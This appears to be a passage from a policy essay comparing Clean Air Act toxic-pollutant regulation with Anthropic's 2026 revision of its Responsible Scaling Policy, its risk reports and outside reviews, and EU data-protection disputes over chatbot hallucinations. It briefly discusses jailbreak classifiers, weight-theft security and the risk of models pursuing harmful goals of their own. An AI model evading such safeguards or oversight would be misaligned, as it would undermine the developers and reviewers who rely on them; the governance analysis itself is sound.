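EPA could avoid this difficulty by not listing the substance. Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), shows that listing took longer and longer. Because listing had large consequences and companies were likely to sue, EPA wanted a comprehensive health study first. Each study took one or two years, and a panel of scientific advisers then took three to six months to review it. In 1977 the agency named 37 priority substances. By June 1983 it had started studies of 19 of them, and its advisers had approved two.

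Graham points out that this happened under all five EPA administrators up to then, who came from both parties and differed widely in their commitment to environmental protection. Under President Carter, whose appointees were sympathetic, EPA listed three substances and completed limits for none of them. By 1990 the agency had listed eight substances and regulated seven (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, 1992).

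The limits EPA did issue allowed some emissions. In 1976 it required vinyl chloride plants to use the best available technology. An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by agreeing to tighten the limit and adopt zero emissions as a goal. It proposed a rule with both changes in 1977 but never finalized it. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the law did not require zero risk. It told EPA to decide first what level of risk was acceptable, based only on health, and then to set a margin of safety, for which it could consider cost and technology. The court did not say how much risk was acceptable.

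Benzene illustrates the delay. EPA listed it in 1977, after scientists had established that it causes leukaemia. *Implications of the Precautionary Principle for Environmental Regulation in the United States* (Goldstein and Carruth, 2003) recounts that the agency still had no limits in force six years later. When Ruckelshaus returned to run EPA in 1983, Congress got him to promise quick action. The following year he regulated only some sources of benzene, after comparing the cancer risk from each with the cost of controlling it, although the wording of Section 112 did not call for that comparison.

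### Dwyer and Mendeloff on why strictness produced so little

Dwyer used Section 112 as his main example in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) and called such laws "more symbolic than functional" (quoted in Giovinazzo). He thought they did harm beyond causing delay. Once a legislature has promised complete safety, anyone who proposes a workable limit appears to be trading lives for money. Environmental groups feel they must defend the promise, companies fight every listing because of what may follow, and officials cannot openly discuss how much risk to accept.

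Environmental groups were more flexible than this account suggests. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, written sixteen years after the law, describes environmentalists who offered to accept limits based on the best available technology if EPA would list many more substances. Neither EPA nor Congress took up the offer at the time. In 1982 a House committee voted 22 to 20 for a bill that would have listed the 37 priority substances automatically unless EPA decided otherwise within four years, but Congress never passed it.

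*Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation* (1981), by the policy analyst John Mendeloff, covered workplace safety as well as air pollution. Mendeloff argued that when each rule is very strict, companies contest it, the agency has to gather more proof, and officials and politicians become reluctant to start on another. He suggested that an agency might do more good by issuing five rules a year that each cut exposure by half than by issuing one that cuts it by 95 percent.

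Suppose that forty substances each kill 20 people a year, and that deaths fall in proportion to exposure. The strict agency prevents 19 deaths a year with its first rule, and the milder agency prevents 50 with its first five. After eight years the milder agency has regulated all forty substances and prevents 400 deaths a year. The strict agency reaches that level only in its twenty-second year. If no new hazards appear, the strict agency will eventually prevent 760 deaths a year, which is why environmental and labour groups might prefer strict rules in the long run. Under Section 112, EPA actually regulated about one substance every three years, so it would have needed more than a century to regulate forty.

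Mendeloff thought the logic of his argument was strong, but wrote that the claim that strictness had deprived Americans of substantial health benefits rested on "a much weaker empirical case". His evidence consisted mainly of examples. EPA had delayed its vinyl chloride rule for almost three years because it did not want to defy the law or close the industry. The only major OSHA rule that industry had not challenged in court, on the chemical acrylonitrile, did not push firms to the limit of what was feasible.

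He mentions two explanations that compete with his own, a shortage of qualified staff and uncertainty about the science. OSHA was also slow, although it had to show only that its limits were feasible. By 1981 it had regulated just 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single rule that set no exposure limits. An impossible mandate can't explain that record, though Mendeloff would answer that OSHA also chose the strictest limits it thought the courts would accept. Graham adds that the Senate committee behind Section 112 had only a few exceptionally dangerous pollutants in mind. By that measure, seven was not such a poor result, and the failure was in applying a law designed for a handful of substances to dozens of suspected carcinogens.

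### The 1990 rewrite

In 1990 Congress replaced the system with one that set limits first by what plants could achieve and only later by health risk. It listed 189 pollutants itself and ordered EPA to set limits for the industries that emitted them, based on the best control that plants could achieve, taking cost into account. Existing plants generally had to match the average of the cleanest 12 percent in their industry, and new plants had to match the best similar plant. Some years after setting the limits, EPA would check whether the remaining emissions still posed an unacceptable risk, and tighten the limits if they did.

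EPA has since issued limits for well over a hundred kinds of industrial source, and it estimates that emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74 percent between 1990 and 2017. That figure includes vehicles and the effects of state rules, so the decline can't all be credited to the new system, and it measures emissions rather than illnesses. But EPA did regulate faster, covering most of the industries on its list in about fifteen years after regulating only seven substances in the previous twenty.

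Wichers and colleagues thought in 1992 that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. Goldstein and Carruth objected that it made plants install controls whether or not their emissions were dangerous. They thought it drew attention away from the worst substances, discouraged research into health effects, and could hold back better control technology. Defenders of harm-based limits make the last objection to any standard based on current practice.

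### City air

The health limits for outdoor air, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2001, have the longest record of missed deadlines. The states originally had until the mid-1970s to meet them. In 1977 Congress extended the deadline to 1982, or to 1987 for places with severe ozone or carbon monoxide. Many cities missed the 1982 deadline, but Congress failed to agree on a new law, and EPA found ways to avoid imposing the full consequences. Cities missed the 1987 deadline as well. In 1990 Congress gave cities between three and twenty years to meet the ozone limit, depending on how bad their ozone was. Los Angeles, which had the worst, got until 2010 and missed that deadline too. It now has until 2038 to meet a newer, stricter limit.

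In 2002, 146 million Americans, about half the population, lived in areas that violated at least one of the health limits. In the early 2020s the figure was still about 100 million. Judged by compliance alone, the policy appears to have failed for half a century.

The EPA estimates that total emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled in size. Los Angeles air contained 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does now, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

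Both sets of figures can be right because EPA has tightened the limits as scientists have found harm at lower concentrations. In 1997 it set the ozone limit at 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, and in 2015 it reduced this to 0.070. A city whose ozone level stayed at 0.075 would have met the first limit and violated the second. Counting the people who live in violating areas is therefore a poor way to judge whether a health-based limit is working.

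It is harder to say how much of the improvement the city limits caused, because other rules also reduced pollution. Exhaust limits made cars cleaner. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that lead began to disappear from petrol when EPA required unleaded fuel for cars with converters. New factories had to meet separate rules that took cost into account. The city limits contributed mainly by requiring states to keep finding further reductions. Since 1990, an area that misses its ozone deadline has generally moved into a stricter category, which gives it more time but also imposes more compulsory measures, such as permits for smaller factories. The area has to do more but is not shut down, much as Jones's graduated fine gives a firm a reason to improve even when it cannot comply.

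The record is also some evidence against the prediction that an impossible rule breeds contempt. Officials learned that deadlines would be extended, and some surely planned on it, but they kept reducing pollution. They might have done more if they had expected the government to enforce the deadlines.

### Why the outcomes differed

The car standards were closer to feasible than a zero limit on carcinogens, which explains part of the contrast. Catalytic converters already worked on mining machinery in the 1950s, and by 1972 one test car had met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. No filter can bring benzene emissions to zero while plants keep using benzene. But EPA never imposed a zero limit on a carcinogen. For most of those twenty years, officials were avoiding a requirement they might face, and the courts eventually agreed that EPA did not have to set a zero limit.

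What happened if officials did nothing probably mattered more. Congress wrote the car limits into the law with a date, so they would take effect unless somebody acted to stop them, and carmakers had to apply for relief in public hearings. Under Section 112, no limit existed until EPA listed a substance, so delay left chemical plants with no rule. The limits for city air fell between the two, because the deadlines arrived automatically but EPA had to impose the consequences of missing them.

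The airbag requirement that the Transportation Department put forward in 1969 supports this explanation. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares it with the exhaust limits and argues that the way officials carry out such policies strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. Because the airbag requirement was an agency's own rule, the agency could postpone, rewrite or withdraw it, and it did all three. Airbags became compulsory in every new car only in the late 1990s, after Congress ordered it.

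Competition also helped. Converter makers stood to sell millions of devices if the exhaust limits survived, and Volvo could win customers by meeting them early, so both had a reason to show that GM was wrong about what was possible. Makers of benzene-capture equipment had no comparable market until EPA listed benzene.

These explanations are hard to separate because the standards differed in several ways at once. The 1990 rewrite has the same problem. Congress made the limits achievable and took away EPA's discretion over listing in the same law, so either change could explain the faster pace afterwards. Public opinion had also shifted. Goldstein and Carruth note that companies now had to publish the amounts of toxic chemicals they released, and that the industry, expecting public anger, put up relatively little resistance.

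An earlier episode comes closer to separating the two changes. In 1977 Congress kept the strict standard but gave EPA two years to decide whether to list radioactive substances, and one year to decide on arsenic, cadmium and a group of compounds found in soot. Graham reports that by the time Carter left office in 1981, EPA had listed arsenic and the radioactive substances without proposing limits for either, and had made no formal decision on cadmium or the soot compounds. Deadlines were not enough while listing a pollutant still led to such a severe standard. But the 1977 law left the listing decision to EPA, and Congress never tried listing the substances itself while keeping the old standard.

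## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause, and no official could enforce it. The company withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, before it had ever led to a pause. In the Clean Air Act, by contrast, Congress wrote the impossible limits, and the companies that had to meet them wanted them relaxed.

### What the company had promised

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help a person make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 dealt mainly with people of modest means and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-4 and above were for models several generations away, and Anthropic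 left them largely undefined.

In 2026, Anthropic said that when it made the commitment in 2023, it had hoped its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and rivals would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act. It said it had recognised at the time that it probably could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone, such as preventing hostile governments from misusing its models, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then.

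The promise originally had an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding little to a danger that already existed. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the U.S. government to regulate. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, had proposed a similar clause in 2023. GovAI points out that the widened exception, which was in a footnote, made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

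Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, using classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. It also relaxed the level's security requirement at about the time it had to meet it. The requirement already did not cover protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and on 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but skilled employees are among the people best placed to steal a model.

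### The safeguards it could not reach

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the revision, says people generally understood the higher levels to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. The fourth, which corresponded to the old policy's ASL-4 security standard, would protect against theft by state-level adversaries. The fifth would stop top-priority operations by the institutions most skilled at cyberattacks, and RAND called it "currently not possible".

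Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the strong defences the standard required by then, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Besides securing its models, the company would have needed to show that a very capable model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own. Researchers did not know how large that danger was, and some of it might appear only in advanced systems that they could not study beforehand. Spending more money could not guarantee an answer by a given date.

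### What version 3.0 changed

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the exception applies | No promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic must keep them | Anthropic must keep them |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic must have it at a higher threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
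| AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Threshold removed |
| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic must adopt stricter safeguards, largely undefined | Anthropic must pursue its published goals |
| Overall account of risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic published the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will grade its own progress. The goals are aspirations, while the ASL-3 safeguards remain a commitment. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards were more effective, if it could do so at a similar cost.

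The Risk Reports cover all the company's publicly available models and any unreleased models that it decides add significant risk. Each report must explain the company's reasons for any decision to continue. If one of those reasons is that rivals are creating the same danger anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

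In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even though the policy no longer required it to. It also clarified that the threshold for AI research meant a doubling in the pace at which AI systems improve, which is harder to reach than a doubling in researchers' productivity. For example, if half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from extra computing power, and AI doubles what the researchers produce, overall progress is only 50 percent faster.

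### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the revision the next month. He says a voluntary pause was never a central aim. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safety, give regulators something to copy and help people agree on the risks.

On the first of these aims, Karnofsky compares goals the company could reach with goals it could not. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from people seeking help with weapons. Researchers could invent better classifiers, but other staff had to run them cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption and persuade the cloud companies that resell the models to use the same protections.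 Many of these people had other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky believes the company's defences became much stronger as a result, but he is less sure that this particular defence was worth so much effort.

Security had a more mixed record. The company worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from routine security. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it required preventing theft by even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had.

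The urgency disappeared at ASL-4. As Karnofsky saw it, staff could either try long shots that would probably waste their time or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record.

ASL-4 was harder than ASL-3, but it was also further away and mostly undefined, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. People may neglect a vague requirement even if they could meet it. The jailbreak goal, Karnofsky's best example, also came with a threat that the company might have to stop training or releasing models. He thinks the goal worked mostly because everyone knew that the leadership publicly supported it. If he is right, the Roadmap can work nearly as well without the threat, but we can't tell from the ASL-3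 experience whether the threat or the leadership's support mattered.

#### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky's more serious complaint is that the promise distorted the company's view of danger. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to slow down or stop, which could badly damage the company and, in his view, would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements.

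An entry that Anthropic published two weeks before the revision gives a little independent support. The company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A subjective judgement is prone to bias when one answer carries a large penalty. The entry does not show that this judgement was biased, since an honest evaluator would also find such a borderline case hard.

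Otherwise the evidence is mostly Karnofsky's testimony. He designed the new policy, works for the company and is married to one of its founders. But an employee gains little credit by revealing that colleagues felt pressure to understate danger. His account is probably better evidence of what the pressure felt like than of whether removing the promise was the right remedy, because an outside evaluator could have relieved the same pressure with the promise still in place.

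#### The grey zone

The 2023 plan assumed that tests would reveal when a model became dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide "grey zone" in which nobody can make a good case that the risk is low or a convincing case that it is high. Suppose people would regard a yearly chance of catastrophe below 0.1 percent as low and one above 5 percent as high. If the evidence were compatible with anything from 0.05 to 10 percent, an honest evaluator could not say that the risk was low or that it was high.

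His example is ASL-3, which Anthropic adopted because it could no longer show that the danger from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a costly randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. Anthropic explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help a person succeed in a laboratory. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results are.

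A company that pauses in the grey zone cannot easily persuade others to join it. Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic paused in the political climate of early 2026, it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought a developer is more credible calling for a slowdown while it is ahead, much as a chess player's offer of a draw carries more weight from a winning position. He could imagine circumstances that would justify pausing alone, but he could not define them in advance.

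The grey zone also supports the opposite policy. A drug company whose trial gives an unclear result normally can't sell the drug, because the law requires the company to prove safety rather than the regulator to prove harm. Anthropic's promise also put the burden of proof on the company, and it would have mattered most when the evidence was unclear. Karnofsky's argument gives a reason to doubt that one company's pause would change what the others do, but no reason to think that a model in the grey zone is safe.

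### What employees had said the promise meant

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, the same image from the story of Ulysses that Giovinazzo uses for the Clean Air Act. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some of them also told Habryka they were aiming to resist state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they failed.

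When a critic wrote that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic had not read it. After the policy was revised, Hubinger said he had only meant that it stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. That reading is possible, but people who ask when a company will stop usually want to know what it will do, and they learn little about that if the company can move the line when it gets there.

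Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely confirmed Habryka's account. Thomas wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than the new policy does. He thought this showed poor judgement, including his own, but exempted Karnofsky, who had been consistent throughout. He also considers version 3.0 an improvement. His admission is good evidence because it supports the critics against his own employer.

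Habryka thought Anthropic was right to drop the old policy because it was "obviously unworkable and should have never been published", but that the company should still answer for breaking its word. He would like Anthropic to stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause, but for reasons other than the promise. On this view, Anthropic's mistake was to present as a duty what it could only treat as an aspiration, and relaxing the standard later could not undo the benefits the company had gained in the meantime.

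Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, listed some of those benefits. He argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment. But he disagreed about regulation, because he saw voluntary commitments as a trial that would make similar laws more likely. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a promise that can't be met can do harm by making a law seem unnecessary, even when nobody tries to meet the promise.

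The timing made matters worse. Thomas said many staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. In the meantime, outsiders kept treating the pause as a promise.

Zvi preferred openly changing the policy to silently breaching it, but he argued that only people's anger at a broken promise had enforced the commitment. Karnofsky had complained that outsiders treated every weakening of the policy as dishonourable, and saw this as a reason to make fewer rigid commitments. Zvi replied that companies that avoid promises because people object to broken ones will have no way to bind themselves. He thought that goals make a company more likely to act, but do little to hold it once it decides it would rather not.

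Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could stop development. Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, worried that without that rule, danger could rise a little with each model without any one moment that raised an alarm.

### GovAI's analysis and the question of rivals

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, first viewed the revision rather negatively but became more positive. They describe three options. Anthropic could have paused as promised, but by its own reasoning it would then have lost its influence and its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception when the time came, but then it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added very little risk. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise openly and offer something in its place.

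Williams and Freund still saw drawbacks. A pause would have credibly shown that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get the same reaction. Anthropic also chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an independent review only when a model is extremely capable and the company has redacted a significant part of the report. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of spending on the Roadmap. They added that if it really believed no company could keep the risks low on its own, it should have campaigned harder for laws.

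They also feared that other companies would follow. Eleven had adopted similar policies since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. A rival could now say that even Anthropic had found the old commitments unrealistic, and drop its own without offering Risk Reports or a Roadmap in their place.

This prediction is difficult to test, partly because OpenAI had already announced in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that later weakened its policy could have been following OpenAI, responding to the same competition or copying Anthropic. There is no clear case of a rival lowering its safeguards because Anthropic dropped its promise, but this is weak evidence, since companies rarely say whom they are copying.

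In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps to the whole industry. He does not show that the first led to the second. If it did, Anthropic kept some influence over how others behave after dropping its promise to pause.

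### Whether the risk reports became franker

Karnofsky predicted that staff would find it easier to be honest once a bad finding no longer risked forcing the company to pause. The reports published since then are a rough test of that prediction.

The first report, in February 2026, concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR (2026) agreed, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This was a poor start, but the outside check did some good, since Anthropic had given METR non-public material and was expected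 to correct the report in response.

The second report appeared on 14 August and ran to 186 pages. A blog post on its security aspects, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Companies do not usually volunteer such things, and these disclosures are some of the better evidence for Karnofsky's prediction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi complained that the company several times conceded a version of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

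Anthropic was less frank in the public version of its report than in the private one about how much AI had accelerated its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's public statement that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A doubling in the pace of AI progress was also the threshold in its safety policy. METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

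The public statement was literally consistent with the company's central estimate, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but readers could not tell how close the company thought it was to the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

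This counts against Karnofsky's prediction. By August the threshold no longer threatened to halt the company, yet the company's public wording still leaned toward reassurance. It still had other motives, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and did not want to help its competitors. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's verdict.

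The episode also supports one part of the new policy. Without a report and an outside reader, nobody outside the company would have known that the two versions differed. The terms of outside review seem to have improved as well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of part of the August report, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In November, METR had the right to say whether the company had redacted anything and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. However, Anthropic could have introduced reports and reviewers without giving up the promise to pause, so their success is not evidence that Anthropic had to drop the promise. Karnofsky answers that the old promise would have put pressure on the reports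 too.

### The threshold that the company said it had met

METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research.

By July 2026 Anthropic's policy set the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI was a plausible cause. The threshold would be met if the company either observed this pace or expected it. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right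 now* (2026) that the company had already met it. Anthropic agreed in a new filing on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A document published the day before the filing said that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself.

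Anthropic's old policy used a doubling of progress to define its highest research threshold. Declaring that threshold crossed would have required safeguards that Karnofsky thought the company could not build. It would have had to pause, use the exception or argue that the threshold was still some way off. Under the new policy it mainly had to pursue its published goals, and it said openly that it had crossed the threshold, as Karnofsky's argument predicts.

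The support is weak because the company had other reasons to be candid. METR had just published an estimate of about two, which Anthropic had seen beforehand in order to redact it. A company selling shares can also face lawsuits if it misleads investors. And the old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the new one included what the company expected, so the old policy might not have forced a decision in November. Critics can add that a company may admit a risk more readily when doing so no longer commits it to pause, but the admission is then less useful because it changes little.

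### Goals met early, and a delay of six weeks

The Roadmap has had some early successes. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised and finished an internal report on how its data policies affected its safeguards. In October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a harder goal almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and judged that the system did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

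Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence of reaching this goal, so the goal resembles the runner's personal record. But launching a research project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to produce, and the company itself judged the jailbreak comparison. These successes suggest that reachable goals get finished, which few critics had denied. They did not bring security against state attackers within reach.

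On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and better protection of its weights than it had at the time, and no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

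Nine months after dropping its promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic paused because it wanted better safeguards. The delay is the best evidence so far against the view that a company without a binding commitment will never stop. It is also consistent with the April 2026 clarification that Anthropic remained free to pause. In his criticism of version 3.0, Zvi had promised to admit that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Whether six weeks meets that condition is debatable. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is very short compared with the years Karnofsky thought it might take to meet the old security standard.

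The cost of pausing is also uncertain. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but if investors welcomed the delay, a short pause may harm a company acting alone less than Anthropic suggested in February. That would strengthen the case for the old commitment, but only for pauses about as short as this one.

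Nolan also describes growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. Anthropic has published nothing that settles whether this criticism contributed to the delay. If it did, the anger Zvi described can still influence the company without a formal promise. If Amodei would have ordered the delay anyway, the delay is better evidence for Karnofsky's trust in people who want to reduce risk and are free to do so.

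Under a promise to pause, outsiders would have known in advance what would make Anthropic stop. They learned of this delay only after it had begun, and the company chose both its length and the standard that would end it. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if the company came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This condition is much vaguer than the one in the 2023 policy, and Anthropic alone will judge whether it has been met.

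## AI laws that were said to demand the impossible

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, but a company that thinks a law demands the impossible has to persuade a regulator or a legislature. AI companies and their allies have tried this several times since 2021. European data protection authorities refused to accept impossibility as an excuse. EU lawmakers softened one demand in the AI Act and postponed many others. California's legislators weakened a safety bill, which the governor then vetoed, and New York's legislators removed a ban on dangerous releases before it took effect.

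### The duty to be accurate about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct wrong data, and people can demand corrections. A bank can correct a wrong birth date by changing one field in a database, but a language model has no such field. It predicts likely words from patterns spread across billions of numbers and may produce a plausible birth date for someone it has learned almost nothing about.

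*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026) describes hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent, as an inherent feature of these models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Italy's data protection authority that no developer could make a language model 100 percent accurate. No model so far has been. A chatbot that answered a million questions a day about real people and got 99.9 percent of them right would still give 1,000 false answers a day.

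A developer could avoid most of these errors by making the chatbot decline questions about individuals. According to CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations*, the digital rights group noyb complained in 2024 that OpenAI would filter or block requests tied to a name but would not correct the answers. The complainant was a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not block the date without also blocking everything else about that person, so it could have complied only by withholding true information as well.

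The Italian authority, the Garante, had already allowed for this problem. In March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's answers were sometimes false. In April it agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). One was that people must be able to have false data about themselves corrected or, if current technology made correction impossible, erased. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and offered a form for objections and erasure requests. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* explains that, in practice, people seemed able to stop ChatGPT from repeating a falsehood but not to have it corrected.

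In May 2024, a taskforce of the EU's data protection authorities stated in a preliminary report on ChatGPT that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" (quoted in The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*). The taskforce reasoned that the GDPR obliges companies to build data protection into a system when they design it. On this view, a developer that chooses a technology with no way of correcting a record has itself made compliance impossible.

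This is a good answer to a developer that ignored a safer design, but a weaker one if no such design exists. The provision on design also requires companies to take account of the state of the art and the cost of the measures, so the rule the taskforce relied on partly allows the excuse the taskforce rejected. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reported that the taskforce thought warning users about false answers was useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The taskforce did not set a level of accuracy that would be sufficient.

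### What the authorities did next

No European data protection authority has yet penalised a developer because its chatbot invented facts about someone. Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but for other breaches, such as failing to report a data leak and having no system for checking users' ages. It classed the inaccuracy as a continuing breach. OpenAI by then had a recognised European base in Ireland, so the Garante passed that charge to Ireland's Data Protection Commission without deciding it.

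In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole fine. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court considered only jurisdiction, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court held that the Garante should have sent the entire case to Ireland once OpenAI was established there.

The noyb complaint about the birth date took a similar route. According to the group's timeline, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not for Austria alone to handle, and the Irish commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending late that year.

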